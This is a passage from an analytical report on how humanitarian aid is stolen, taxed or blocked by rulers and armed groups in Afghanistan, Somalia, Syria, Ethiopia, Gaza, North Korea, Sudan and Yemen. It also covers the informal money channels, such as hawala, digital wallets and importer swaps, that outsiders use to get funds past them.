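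| Olken | Warehouse records and household surveys | At least 18% | Losses before the warehouse and after delivery |

These rates describe losses at different stages of aid delivery, so they don't contradict one another. Suppose politicians send 7.5% of a programme's money abroad and village heads steal 18% of the rest. The total loss is about 24%, but neither an offshore study nor a village survey would measure all of it. None of the four methods was designed to measure taxation of aid after it is delivered.

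Losses also vary with the kind of money. Tracking surveys of school spending other than wages found 41% missing in Tanzania and 50% in Ghana, according to the Ugandan replication. Researchers often choose to study such programmes because they are easy to steal from, so the results may overstate losses elsewhere. Losses can also depend on who provides the money. Earlier research on oil income in badly governed countries found that 15% leaked to havens, twice the rate for aid. Andersen and colleagues think donors' monitoring may explain the gap.

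A single rate for all aid would therefore mean little, though people quote one. A Center for Global Development post describes a US congressional hearing at which the chairman said the World Bank estimates that 20% of aid is lost to corruption each year. The post's author, who used to work on such estimates at the Bank, thought this "didn't sound quite right".

Aid losses are hardest to measure where they are worst. A tracking survey needs treasury records and officials willing to share them, and Olken's method needs a statistics office that can send interviewers to villages. Uganda and Indonesia met these conditions, and Uganda's government published its transfers after learning how bad the losses were. A predatory elite that lives on diverted grants would have a strong reason to refuse the survey. Even the offshore study depends on regular World Bank payments, and its 22 main countries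 don't include Somalia or North Korea.

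## How do rulers and armed groups take humanitarian aid?

Most of the evidence on aid stolen under the worst rulers comes from interviews, leaked investigations and relief agencies' own reports of losses. These sources give a much better picture of how aid is stolen than of how much is stolen.

How rulers and armed groups take aid depends on what they control. A government can license charities and set an exchange rate, while a landowner with a few armed men can wait until people receive their money and then demand a share. Both can also ask for something in return for humanitarian access, the ability of workers and supplies to reach people in need, because it usually depends on the consent of whoever holds the territory.

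### Afghanistan: staff, contractors and lists

Donors provided $10.72 billion of aid to Afghanistan between the Taliban takeover in August 2021 and the American decision to end most US aid in 2025. In *A Broken Aid System* (2025), the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US government's watchdog for aid to the country, examines how the Taliban interfered with this aid. Its staff interviewed almost 90 people, including UN officials, aid workers and businessmen, most of whom wanted to remain anonymous.

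Much of the Taliban's power over aid comes from the approvals it requires. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) must get a licence from the economy ministry and then negotiate a memorandum of understanding with the ministry responsible for its field. After that it negotiates with provincial officials and then with local ones, who can reopen whatever the ministry agreed. Officials at any stage can withhold approval until they get what they want. The managers of one nutrition project told the Taliban that they would hire only qualified people. After months of talks they still had no agreement, and the money went back to the donor.

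Rulers and armed groups often demand a say in whom aid organisations hire. When the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) surveyed seven NGOs in August 2023, six reported interference in whom they employed. Some NGOs had to pay salaries to Taliban members who never came to the office. Others hired people who then influenced the organisation's work from inside.

The Taliban also influence who gets contracts. Five NGO officials said the Taliban made them rent cars and houses from officials or use suppliers with Taliban ties. Another said a friend who sold fuel to the UN had to accept a relative of the interior minister as a partner, although the relative hadn't invested anything. In a case like that, the fuel still arrives and the invoice is genuine, so an auditor looking for missing goods would find none.

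The most direct way to take aid is to influence who receives it. One NGO director said that 50 of the people who collected money from a cash programme for widows were Taliban men. Another aid worker said that the governor of Kandahar had demanded thousands of World Food Programme (WFP) food cards. Interviewees also said that the Taliban steered aid towards Pashtun areas, where many of their supporters live, and away from Hazara and Tajik ones. Selectorate theory predicts something like this, because food cards let rulers reward supporters at little expense.

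The theories also predicted that a ruler would be more willing to let in health care than cash. The US Institute of Peace, which SIGAR cites, found that the Taliban object less to health projects because their own fighters and communities benefit from them. But several interviewees said that officials confiscated imported medicine, or held it until it expired, and then made NGOs buy from suppliers who gave the officials a cut.

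Some diverted aid still reaches people who need it. The European Union counts aid as diverted even if a local authority gives it to other needy people. In 2024 the UN reported that nine in ten Afghan households struggled to feed themselves, and one aid worker told SIGAR that the people the Taliban choose "usually need it". Olken assumed in his Indonesian calculation that stolen rice went to the richest household in the district. In Afghanistan the people who receive diverted aid may be almost as poor as those it was meant for, so a leakage rate could overstate the loss to poor people as a whole. The rate would still not measure the harm to a Hazara family that the Taliban keep off the list, or the loyalty that the Taliban gain from the family that replaces it.

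### What the Afghan figures measure

SIGAR's smallest and best-documented figure comes from a questionnaire it sent to all 144 organisations that had worked on US-funded aid since the Taliban takeover. Of the 65 that replied, 38 had paid the Taliban a total of at least $10.9 million in taxes, fees, customs duties and utility bills. US law allows such payments when delivering aid requires them.

That is about 0.3% of the $3.83 billion the United States gave. The real figure must be higher, since more than half of the organisations didn't reply. Also, 64% of US aid went first to international bodies, and UN agencies do not collect data on what the groups they fund pay the Taliban.

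The bribery figures are much larger, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Ten people independently described corruption among senior UN staff in Afghanistan to SIGAR. Interviewees estimated that bribes for a contract ranged from 5 to 50% of its value, and some said that Taliban officials took a share. SIGAR could not confirm these allegations. Even if they are true, part of the money went to UN employees rather than Afghanistan's rulers.

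A third figure, that only "30 to 40 percent" of donors' money reached the population, is one person's estimate, though people often quote it as SIGAR's finding. The director of a partner organisation said that "maybe around" that share remained after taxes, fees, bribery and extortion. The director may have been right about familiar projects, but could not know the rate for $10.72 billion of aid from the work of one organisation. The digital payment experiment in three Afghan cities, for instance, used a much shorter delivery chain.

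The Taliban rejected the allegations. A spokesman for the economy ministry told the Associated Press that organisations delivered aid through UN offices and that Taliban institutions did not intervene. This denial is hard to believe, because SIGAR obtained two agreements that required NGOs to "collaborate" with a Taliban representative on hiring. The UN mission acknowledged attempts at interference. It said it investigates corruption allegations promptly and asked anyone with evidence to report it through confidential channels.

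People in Afghanistan have good reason not to report the theft of aid. A man who monitored WFP deliveries told SIGAR that reports of theft reached the Taliban, who beat members of his team, so he and his colleagues censored themselves.

### Somalia: taking a cut after delivery

In Somalia, the best-documented losses happen after recipients have their money. Lynch (2023), in *UN probes pay-for-aid scam in Somalia*, described a confidential UN investigation of camps for people displaced by drought and war. Landowners, clan leaders, police and local officials were taxing aid recipients and threatening to beat or arrest anyone who refused to pay.

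The investigators reportedly found diversion at all 55 camps they sampled, according to *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, which relied on press accounts of the leak. Many residents complained that they had to hand over up to half their cash. The camp count shows how widespread diversion was but not how much people lost, since a camp where a few families paid a small fee would count the same as one where everyone lost half their cash.

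The people who collect this money are often gatekeepers, local figures who control access to recipients and take a cut. Nisar Majid and Guhad Adan describe the business in the Somali Cash Consortium's *Role of Gatekeepers in Somalia* (2024), which draws on fieldwork in five towns. In Mogadishu and Baidoa, a camp owner typically rents a plot for five years, clears the bushes, builds a few latrines and registers the camp with the local authorities. Brokers persuade families to move there, and the owner feeds them for the first week and then lobbies aid agencies to visit.

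Setting up a camp costs the owner between $1,000 and $5,000. In return, residents agree to give up half of any cash or vouchers they receive. The most common division of $100 is:

| Who gets it | Amount |
|---|---|
| Resident | $50 |
| Camp owner | $20 |
| Landowner, as rent | $10 |
| Security | $10 |
| Local authority, NGO or UN staff | $10 |

To see why people go into this business, suppose that 100 households each receive $50 a month (an invented figure). The owner's own share would be $1,000 a month, enough to recover even the largest outlay in five months. But if no aid comes, the owner loses the investment. The owner therefore requires residents to look desperate whenever aid workers visit and to keep the payments secret.

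Erik Bryld has studied displacement in Mogadishu for more than a decade. According to U4's summary of his view, private owners built camps because neither the state nor aid agencies had built proper ones, and the owners want a return on their money. He thinks "simple extortion" is the wrong description because residents who got poor value would move to another camp.

If Bryld is right, the loss is smaller than it looks. People would probably have to pay for housing and protection anyway. Leaving out the $10 for rent and the $10 for security reduces the loss after delivery (*p* in the earlier formula) from 50% to 30%. Part of the owner's $20 may also be a fair return on a risky investment.

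The argument depends on whether residents can leave. According to the Somali Cash Consortium, an earlier project that Bryld and colleagues documented wrongly assumed that people could move between Mogadishu's camps in search of better terms. Many people in Mogadishu and Baidoa call the system modern slavery because of the limits on movement. In *Powerful networks impose taxes on aid in Somalia*, Thomas and Majid responded to Bryld by calling for an end to these taxes. Yet some residents think the cut is reasonable because the owner attracted the aid and helped them when they arrived. The rent and security charges probably pay for something, but residents can't negotiate the price.

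The size of the cut also varies widely. U4 cites one village where a relief committee's chairman took $3 from each $55 payment, and camps in Galkayo where gatekeepers and local officials each took a third.

In the border town of Belet Hawa, where local people have plenty of land and most displaced people belong to the dominant clan, gatekeepers take none of the aid after it is delivered. But a local official told Majid and Adan that an NGO might take 200 of the cards from a project meant for 1,000 households to deal with pressure from clans and others. A survey of registered recipients would find no taxation, because those cards never reached the intended households.

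Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that holds territory in southern and central Somalia, taxes aid agencies. Agencies have described a normal rate of 30% of a project's budget, which they could negotiate down. Most of this evidence dates from the 2010s, though experts told U4 that the payments continue and are an "open secret". The group has also burned relief supplies, whereas Olson's revenue-seeking bandit would have sold them. Many agencies stay away, and people in the group's territory receive only a fraction of the aid that goes to government-held areas. Low coverage may be a bigger problem for them than leakage.

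A later dispute shows how hard it can be to establish whether even a single theft occurred. Around the start of 2026, the United States suspended aid to Somalia, alleging that Somali federal officials had destroyed a WFP warehouse and seized the food in it. The Somali government denied this. WFP officials said workers had demolished part of the warehouse to expand it, and that nobody had diverted any food. In late January, the United States announced it would resume support for WFP after the Somali government reportedly made new commitments to protect aid.

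### Syria: losing half of each dollar at the bank

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria took aid by making humanitarian agencies exchange their dollars at an official rate far below the black-market rate. Natasha Hall and two co-authors estimated the loss in *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid* (2021), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

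In March 2021 a dollar was worth 4,700 Syrian pounds on the black market, but aid agencies received only 1,500 for each one they exchanged. They lost 68 cents of each dollar, slightly more than the "nearly two-thirds" that CSIS reports.

UN agencies would not or could not say how many dollars they had exchanged, so Hall and her co-authors went through all 779 entries for Syria in the UN's procurement records for 2019 and 2020. They used the contractors' locations to identify contracts that the UN had probably paid in Syrian pounds. These contracts came to at least $113 million in 2020, of which about $60 million was lost in the exchange. CSIS puts the loss at nearly 51 cents per dollar, but its totals give 53. Over the two years, the loss was about $100 million.

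That total covers only UN purchases, so it leaves out salaries, cash assistance and NGO spending. The UN also withheld the names of some contractors, for security or privacy reasons, in contracts worth $75 million. However, the calculation treats the black-market rate as the true value of a dollar, and that rate may include a premium for the risk of arrest. If it does, the loss per dollar would be somewhat smaller.

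It is also unclear how much of the money Assad's government kept. Private banks had to sell half of their foreign currency to the central bank. Importers could buy dollars from the banks at a rate the central bank set, but they needed official approval for their imports. Some of the gain may therefore have gone to favoured businessmen, which would still have helped Assad, who depended on them.

Other governments, including the Houthi authorities in Yemen, have used the same method. In South Sudan in 2015, people with political connections bought dollars for 3 local pounds and sold them for 9, according to a report that SIGAR cites. SIGAR suspects that officials in Afghanistan profit from currency trading too, but it has less evidence. It calculated that the Taliban's central bank would have gained $133 million, or about 4%, if it had made 3 afghanis on each dollar of the $3.6 billion that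 the UN flew into the country, though nobody has shown that the bank did this.

Exchange losses can fall quickly when a government agrees to a better rate. The UN reportedly negotiated with Syria in 2021, and the official rate rose to 2,500 pounds to the dollar. By September, 32 cents of each aid dollar was lost in the exchange, down from 68 cents in March. Direct cash transfers would incur the same loss if recipients had to collect them in local currency at the official rate.

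### Ethiopia: organised theft of food

Food is harder to steal in bulk than money because someone has to move it, store it and sell it, but in Ethiopia people stole food aid on a national scale. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the country's largest food aid donor, paused food aid to the northern region of Tigray on May 3, 2023, after finding that people were selling donated food in a local market. A month later it found theft throughout Ethiopia and extended the pause to the whole country, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of USAID Oversight of Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025).

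WFP also halted its food aid. It continued school meals and nutrition support for children and for pregnant and breastfeeding women, according to UN News' *UN suspends food assistance as Ethiopia wrestles with aid diversions*.

People stole food aid in Ethiopia in several ways at once. They manipulated the lists of recipients, which the government had insisted on controlling. Ethiopian, Tigrayan and Eritrean forces looted supplies. The Associated Press' *U.S. will resume food aid to millions in Ethiopia after monthslong pause* reports that massive amounts of wheat went to commercial flour mills at 63 or more sites. Addis Standard's *Donor-funded food diversion in Ethiopia ‘coordinated, criminal scheme’* quotes a donors' memo describing a country-wide scheme that covered seven regions and involved federal and regional bodies.

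A US official confirmed that "dozens" of flour mills stopped operating once the food aid was suspended, according to *U.S. resumes assistance to Ethiopia after intense negotiations over corruption* (Houreld, 2023). The mills had probably been grinding stolen wheat. Some may instead have lost customers who brought in their own donated grain, but that seems unlikely to explain the closure of dozens of commercial mills. The investigators' estimates of the total theft were not public.

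When food aid resumed, the Ethiopian government had less control over it. USAID restarted aid to refugees in October 2023 and moved some duties away from the government (Igoe, 2023, *USAID resumes food aid to refugees in Ethiopia after theft scandal*). *US to resume food aid deliveries to Ethiopia* (DW, 2023) reported that deliveries to Ethiopians would restart in December for a one-year trial, after the government agreed to let outsiders monitor distribution.

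WFP first tested its new system on a small scale in Tigray. It then expanded the system to drought- and conflict-affected areas of four regions, while other areas had to wait until the new controls were in place, according to World Food Program USA's *WFP Launches New Operating Model to Restart Food Distribution*. The changes included better tracking of food and ways for communities to report problems (*Ethiopia*, 2024, Africa Research Bulletin). These changes don't show how much theft fell.

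### Gaza: a dispute about whether large-scale theft happened

The United States and Israel backed a new aid operation in Gaza, the privately run Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which used armed guards. They justified it by saying that Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the territory, was stealing supplies on a massive scale. An internal USAID review then found no evidence of systematic theft by Hamas, according to the Reuters report *USAID analysis found no evidence of massive Hamas theft of Gaza aid* (Landay, 2025).

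USAID staff examined 156 losses of US-funded supplies that aid organisations had reported between October 2023 and May 2025. None of the reports alleged that Hamas had benefited. The review sorted the incidents by who was responsible:

| Responsible | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 63 |
| Armed people, including gangs | 35 |
| Unarmed people | 25 |
| Israeli military action | 11 |
| Corrupt subcontractors | 11 |
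| Corrupt aid staff | 5 |
| Other | 6 |

The review also found that the Israeli military indirectly caused another 33 losses, for example by making aid groups use routes where looting was likely. Theft, diversion and fraud affected less than 1% of the aid, according to PolitiFact's *Trump cites $60 million in US food aid to Gaza*.

US officials rejected the findings. A State Department spokesperson said that videos showed Hamas looting aid, but did not provide any. A White House spokesperson questioned whether the review existed and said that a "deep state operative" had probably written it. The Israeli military cited intelligence reports that Hamas had sold aid supplies or given them to its fighters, and said this involved as much as 25% of the aid. Hamas denied stealing aid. Reuters could not verify either side's claims, and Israel has not published proof of systematic theft.

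The review was limited because aid groups often discovered a theft without learning who was responsible, and because the reviewers had lost access to classified information. Nobody could vet the people who received aid, so some of it may have gone to Hamas officials. Incident reports would also exclude any tax that Hamas collected from traders or families after delivery. Still, the public evidence gives little support to the claim of massive theft before delivery, and the 25% figure is based on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

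The Gaza reviewers and SIGAR also disagree about how aid groups report theft. The reviewers said that aid groups tended to over-report theft by organisations on US terrorism lists, because they feared losing funding if they missed a case. SIGAR found that the same fear led groups in Afghanistan to hide theft. They could both be right, because a group will report too much if it expects punishment for silence and too little if it expects punishment for the theft itself. The number of reported incidents is therefore a poor way to compare theft between countries.

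### What suspending aid costs recipients

Donors suspended food aid to Ethiopia, and the government gave up some control over it. But the suspension affected 20 million people. Hundreds of people in Tigray, and possibly thousands, starved to death after it began, according to the Associated Press. A two-year war had ended there only months earlier, and drought had hurt harvests, so the suspension was not the only cause.

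Even when much of the aid is stolen, some reaches people, and a suspension stops that too. Suppose, with invented figures, that donors send 100 a month and thieves take 50. If donors suspend aid for six months, recipients lose 300. If reforms then reduce theft to 25 a month, recipients gain an extra 25 a month and take a year to recover what they lost. If theft falls only to 40, they take two and a half years. Later improvements cannot make up the loss to anyone who starved during the suspension.

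Stopping aid brings no later gain if the donor never resumes it. By April 2025 the United States had ended most of its aid to Afghanistan. The State Department said it ended emergency food programmes there "to mitigate Taliban interference". According to SIGAR, the UN's humanitarian office predicted that up to seven million Afghans could lose critical health care that year unless other donors provided more money. If the director's guess that only 30 to 40% of aid got through was right, Afghans still lost 30 to 40 cents for every dollar the cut saved.

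Suspending aid also makes theft harder to detect. U4 reports that Somali recipients and aid workers worry that exposing diversion will lead donors to cut aid. The European Commission did temporarily suspend funding for WFP's work in Somalia after the 2023 leak. A woman who reports her camp's owner risks eviction, and if donors believe her, her neighbours may also lose their aid.

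## Can money get in when a ruler refuses entry to aid?

Rulers can stop aid too, and a ruler who keeps relief workers out also hides how badly his people need them. Governments and armed groups have done this in North Korea, Sudan and Yemen. Outsiders have responded with legal arguments, bargaining and convoys that crossed a border without the government's consent. They have also sent money through brokers, traders and phone apps.

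### How consent works

A ruler rarely needs to refuse aid openly, because officials can leave requests for permission unanswered. Foreign staff need visas, imported food must clear customs, and drivers may need an escort and a new travel permit for each trip. Supplies that land at Port Sudan need a government permit before they go anywhere else in Sudan. In northern Yemen, paperwork and travel restrictions have hampered deliveries, surveys of who needs food, and checks on who received it, according to an independent evaluation for WFP (2025). The legal scholar Emanuela-Chiara Gillard warns agencies not to assume that a government's initial consent will let them work safely or without obstruction.

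International law lets governments refuse relief but limits their grounds for doing so. *Oxford Guidance on the Law Relating to Humanitarian Relief Operations* (Akande and Gillard, 2016), written at the request of the UN's humanitarian office, sets out the rules for armed conflicts. In a post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, Akande and Gillard explain that relief always needs the consent of the state where it takes place. The state has fewer grounds for refusing when rebels control the area, and it may never refuse arbitrarily.

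Under three proposed tests, a refusal is arbitrary if it breaches the state's other duties to civilians, for example by starving them as a method of war, if it goes further than military necessity requires, or if officials acted unreasonably or unpredictably, for instance by giving no reasons. A government could lawfully hold up a convoy for two days because of fighting on the road, but it couldn't starve a town into surrender.

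Lawyers disagree about what aid agencies may do after an arbitrary refusal. Amnesty International (2023) argued that impartial relief for Syrians in urgent need required neither the government's consent nor permission from the UN Security Council. TIMEP's *The New Cross-Border Predicament in Syria* (2023), a legal analysis from a Washington policy institute, defended such aid partly because it was carried across the border by NGOs, whose deliveries are harder to describe as one country intervening in another. Even if such aid is legal, drivers still have to get past whoever controls the road.

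### North Korea: food without observers

North Korea's government asked for foreign food in 1995, during a famine that Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate killed between 600,000 and one million people. It then limited what donors could see by closing many counties to foreigners, requiring notice of visits, and refusing for years to admit monitors who spoke Korean. The World Food Programme would not send food to counties its staff couldn't enter, but in the counties they could enter, staff had little idea what happened to the food after they left. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Haggard and Noland thought that around 30% of the food aid might have been diverted.

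They also found that as aid arrived, the government bought less food abroad, which freed money for other spending. In 1999 it cut commercial grain imports to less than 200,000 tons while buying 40 fighter jets from Kazakhstan.

In January 2020 the government closed the border to keep out Covid-19. Foreign aid workers left over the following months, and the last international UN staff departed in March 2021. By late 2025 the government still had not let them return, although it had readmitted some diplomats and Russian tourists. The UN estimated that nearly 12 million people, about 45% of the population, were undernourished in the early 2020s. With no international staff in the country, it could not check that figure against what families were eating.

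### Sudan: two armies that block relief

In April 2023, war broke out in Sudan between the army, which runs the internationally recognised government, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Both have kept food from civilians, in different ways.

The government has used its legal authority over the borders to block aid. The Adre crossing from Chad is one of the best routes into Darfur, the western region where the RSF is strongest. In February 2024 the government withdrew permission for aid to cross there. It did not physically control the crossing, but a humanitarian expert quoted by allAfrica said it had "constitutional control", so the UN could not cross without its approval. Under international pressure, the government reopened Adre on August 15 for three months and later extended the period. By that autumn more than 200 trucks had crossed with aid for over 600,000 people,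 according to UN figures reported by Darfur24.

In the spring of 2024 the RSF besieged El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur. In August 2025 the UN children's agency estimated that 260,000 civilians were still inside, half of them children. WFP had been unable to deliver food there by road for more than a year. The RSF captured the city that October, and in November the UN-backed hunger monitor, the IPC, confirmed famine there and in Kadugli, a besieged town farther east. The army reported breaking the siege of Kadugli in February 2026. Fighting ended both sieges after repeated appeals for humanitarian access had failed.

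### Yemen: a fight over the list

The Houthis, an armed movement also known as Ansar Allah, took Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and have since governed most of the country's people. Their longest dispute with the World Food Programme (WFP) was over who would choose the recipients.

WFP wanted to register recipients biometrically, such as by fingerprint, to keep ghost beneficiaries off the list. When talks stalled in June 2019, it suspended food aid to 850,000 people in Sana'a but continued its nutrition programmes for children and mothers, according to WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*. Houthi leaders said the dispute was about control of the data. Control of data is a reasonable worry in a war, though a ruler who profited from a false list could raise the same objection. The two sides reached an agreement, but eight months after the suspension the system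 still wasn't running in Houthi areas, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*.

The United States then suspended aid itself, which SIGAR describes as having "worked". In January 2020 international NGOs complained to donors about Houthi interference. The Houthis had also announced a 2% tax on aid. Donors agreed on demands that included dropping the tax and registering recipients biometrically. The Houthis cancelled the tax in February, when suspension was still only a threat. In March the United States suspended most of its aid to Houthi-held areas, sparing cholera treatment, care for acute malnutrition and some food. Other donors did not join the suspension.

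When the United States lifted the suspension a year later, aid workers described "an improved environment". The Houthis had made progress on removing unacceptable clauses from aid agreements, approving travel and allowing surveys. These were real gains, but SIGAR relies on aid workers' impressions and does not measure theft before and after the suspension. Because the United States acted without the other donors, it is also hard to know how much a joint suspension would have achieved.

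### What happened after the suspension that worked

The demand for a reliable list was not met. The WFP evaluation found that food aid continued for years using outdated lists. Some families stayed on the lists without having to prove they still qualified, while newly displaced people received only one-off help. This happened in government-held areas too, so the Houthis were not the only obstacle.

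By 2023 WFP was short of money and wanted to cut the number of recipients in the north from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. After nearly a year of talks without agreement, WFP paused general food distributions there in December. The Houthis accepted the smaller number in principle later that month. In 2024 WFP successfully tested a new list of recipients in a few areas and resumed food aid there, but never managed to extend the list to the rest of the north.

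The pause did measurable harm. In May 2024 WFP made a single emergency distribution in eight districts of Hajjah and Hodeidah. Severe food deprivation among assisted households fell from 41% in February to 22% in May, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Yemen*. In the two governorates' other districts, 49% of households were severely deprived in May. Because WFP gave priority to places in great need instead of choosing districts at random, this comparison would tend to understate the benefit.

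The Houthis then began detaining the people who ran the aid programmes. By August 2024 they held more than 60 people, including 13 UN staff, according to UN Geneva (2024). In February 2025 the UN halted work in the Houthi stronghold of Saada after the Houthis detained eight more of its staff, one of whom died in prison. In April the WFP stopped food shipments to Houthi-held areas after the Houthis looted aid worth almost $2 million from a warehouse, according to Africanews' *Humanitarian crisis in Yemen worsens after WFP halts food shipments* (2025).

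The World Food Programme (WFP) suspended its remaining work in Houthi-held areas of Yemen in late August 2025, after the Houthis detained 38 of its employees. It later decided to end the contracts of all 365 staff there, according to L'Orient Today's *WFP terminates all staff contracts in Yemen* (2026). By May 2026 the UN had suspended all its activities in these areas, and the Houthis were holding 73 of its staff, according to WFP (2026).

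That August the Houthis sent at least six detainees for prosecution, including a UN employee and a UN consultant, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026). In September they seized Yemen's Red Sea coast, and more than 120,000 people fled, according to UN figures in Slodkowski's *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate* (2026), which also describes the WFP's plans to help. Ali Ahmad's *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen’s humanitarian lifeline* (2026) reported that November that Mohammad Al-Shami, a UN human rights worker, had died after more than two years in Houthi custody. Yemen's prime minister said more than 70 UN staff remained in custody, according to Euronews' *UN demands investigation after death of staff member held by Houthis* (2026).

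Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, told the Security Council that more than 18 million Yemenis were acutely hungry in June 2026 (UN Transcripts' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). He said the UN had no access to Houthi-held areas and so knew little about conditions there. Some NGOs kept working.

None of this proves that the 2020 suspension was a mistake. The war in Gaza and the Houthis' attacks on shipping changed the group's relations with the outside world, and it might have detained UN staff even without the suspension. But the concessions that the suspension won on travel and paperwork did not last. Threatening to withhold aid works only while the ruler wants the aid to continue, and by 2025 the Houthis were willing to lose it.

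### Syria: crossing the border without consent

The UN has sent aid on a large scale into a country without its government's consent. Bashar al-Assad's government had obstructed relief to rebel-held areas of Syria, so in July 2014 the Security Council passed Resolution 2165, which let UN agencies and their partners deliver aid without the consent of any party to the conflict (American Relief Coalition for Syria, 2022). The UN had to notify the Syrian government, and UN inspectors checked the trucks before they crossed the border.

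About 4.1 million people in northwest Syria needed aid in 2022, and UN officials said the operation reached about 2.7 million people a month. Few other attempts to bypass a ruler have reached nearly as large a share of the people in need.

The convoys depended on decisions that Assad did not control. Turkey let the trucks leave, and the armed groups on the other side let them in. Russia, Assad's ally, also had to not veto the convoys in the Security Council. The original resolution named four crossings, but the Council had cut them to one by July 2020 under Russian pressure. Russia vetoed a longer renewal in July 2023, and the authorisation expired. Convoys through the main crossing stopped for about two months and resumed only after Assad's government agreed.

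The operation also served people Assad no longer ruled. A family in Damascus gained nothing from it, because his soldiers stood between the border and their home. Other countries could use this method to reach areas a ruler has lost, but it offers little to people still under his control.

### Hawala: moving money without moving banknotes

Money is easier to hide than an aid convoy. Hawala, a centuries-old system of transfers between brokers, doesn't even require the sender's money to cross the border.

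Suppose a nurse in London wants to send $200 to her mother in Herat, Afghanistan. She gives the money and a fee to a broker in London, who gives her a code to pass to her mother. He phones a broker in Herat. The mother gives that broker the code and collects the money in afghanis, the local currency, often on the same day. The London broker now owes the Herat broker $200. They might settle the debt when a Herat merchant needs to pay a foreign supplier. The merchant gives afghanis to the Herat broker, and the London broker pays the supplier.

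The need to settle debts limits how much money hawala can move. If much more money is going into Afghanistan than coming out, the Herat broker eventually runs out of afghanis. He then needs merchants who want to pay for imports, or someone has to bring him cash. A large hawala network therefore depends on trade through ports and customs posts, which a ruler may control even if he can't find the brokers.

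About 85% of Afghans have no bank account, and most financial transactions in the country go through hawala, according to SIGAR. Aid organisations relied heavily on hawala after the Taliban takeover, when international bank transfers stopped. Larger agencies also flew in $100 bills, and some smaller NGOs used cryptocurrency, according to the Center for Global Development. But a USAID official told SIGAR that US Treasury officials wanted to prevent the use of hawala, which leaves little of the paper trail investigators need to detect terrorist financing.

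The largest sums have probably gone to Somalia, through money-transfer companies that grew out of hawala. In 2015 Oxfam and two partner organisations estimated that migrants sent about $1.3 billion a year home to Somalia. Senders typically paid around 5% in fees, and aid agencies have estimated that roughly 40% of Somalis depended on the money. But Somalia's government was too weak to stop these companies and had little reason to try.

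North Korea's government tries much harder to keep money out. A refugee in Seoul usually sends money to a broker's bank account in South Korea or China. The broker's partner inside North Korea then gives the family Chinese yuan, and the family may confirm the payment by calling on a smuggled Chinese phone. Brokers commonly kept about 30% in the 2010s, and refugees have reported fees of 40 to 50% since the border closed in 2020. Part of the fee goes to bribe the officials whom the route is meant to avoid. Estimates from the 2010s put total remittances at perhaps $10 million to $20 million a year, less than a dollar for each North Korean.

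### Venezuela: a digital wallet for health workers

In 2020 the US government and Venezuela's opposition tried to pay the country's health workers directly. The United States had recognised the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as president in place of Nicolás Maduro, and given him control of Venezuelan state accounts in American banks. The plan was to use $19 million from those accounts to pay each worker $100 a month for three months, according to Moneyness' *Stablecoins as route into Venezuela* (2020).

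The American company Circle supplied the money as USDC, a digital currency it backs with dollars. The firm Airtm checked each worker's identity and paid the money into a digital wallet on their phone. The workers could exchange it with other users for local currency, so the aid didn't have to pass through the banking system Maduro controlled.

Maduro tried to block the payments, and in November 2020 CoinDesk described the results as limited so far. But 59,740 doctors and nurses eventually received nearly $18 million in around 178,000 payments, according to an interview that Circle published. That is about three $100 payments per person, as planned.

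These figures come from the companies involved, and they don't show what workers lost when they exchanged the money. The nearly $18 million paid was a little over 5% less than the $19 million planned, and the gap could include fees, unpaid grants or both. The programme reached about 0.2% of Venezuelans and lasted three months. It was also risky for the workers, because Circle cited reports that the government had arrested health workers for speaking out, and a list of people who had accepted money from the opposition would have been useful to the police.

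### Sudan's volunteer kitchens

Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms are neighbourhood groups of volunteers, many of whom organised protests before the war. They cook communal meals. Supporters abroad send them money, often through intermediaries who pay it into a Sudanese banking app called Bankak. The volunteers already live there and buy food at local markets, so they need no visas or convoys.

Sending money through the app costs little, but where banknotes are scarce, traders have charged roughly 10 to 25% to turn an app balance into cash. The total sent is hard to establish because the money comes from so many donors and relatives, but the number of kitchens gives some idea of the scale. Volunteers told the BBC that more than 1,100 kitchens, almost 80% of the total, closed when the United States froze its foreign aid in early 2025, affecting nearly two million people.

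Both sides in the war have detained volunteers. A siege can also close a kitchen even if no one takes its money, because volunteers can't buy food that isn't there. In El Fasher, food became so scarce that families ate animal feed, and more money alone would mostly have raised the price of the food that was left.

### Tankhaa: using a food importer as a bank

Tankhaa is an arrangement between 21 humanitarian organisations and the Qasemi Group, an Afghan company that imports food and fuel. It lets an NGO get local currency in Kabul without flying in dollars. SIGAR describes the steps:

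1. The NGO pays $1 million into the company's bank account in Dubai.
2. The company uses dollars from that account to buy food abroad, imports it into Afghanistan and sells it there for afghanis.
3. It pays 70 million afghanis, worth $1 million at the exchange rate in SIGAR's example, into the NGO's account in Kabul.
4. The NGO uses the money for salaries, rent and other costs.

The Kabul office can lend the NGO the afghanis and collect the dollars in Dubai afterwards. An Afghan businessman told SIGAR that the fee was 3 to 5% and that the arrangement moved $3 million to $4 million a month. At that rate, moving the $3.6 billion that the UN flew into Afghanistan would take 75 to 100 years.

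More importers could join, but a larger system would create problems for Afghans as well as for the Taliban. The UN's dollar shipments support the value of the afghani. If Tankhaa replaced them, the currency could fall and make imported wheat flour more expensive. The arrangement could also help criminals move money out of the country, since it turns afghanis in Kabul into dollars in Dubai.

The Taliban have opposed any arrangement that would reduce their access to dollars, including one similar to Tankhaa's that the World Bank proposed. They could stop Tankhaa because the company's food crosses a border they control and its afghanis go through a bank in their capital.

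### Could any of these routes support a whole country?

| Route | Fee | Largest known flow | How a ruler could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawala-style companies in Somalia | About 5% | About $1.3 billion a year | Ban or arrest brokers, restrict trade |
| Brokers into North Korea | 30%, more recently 40–50% | Perhaps $10–20 million a year | Trace phone calls, seal the border |
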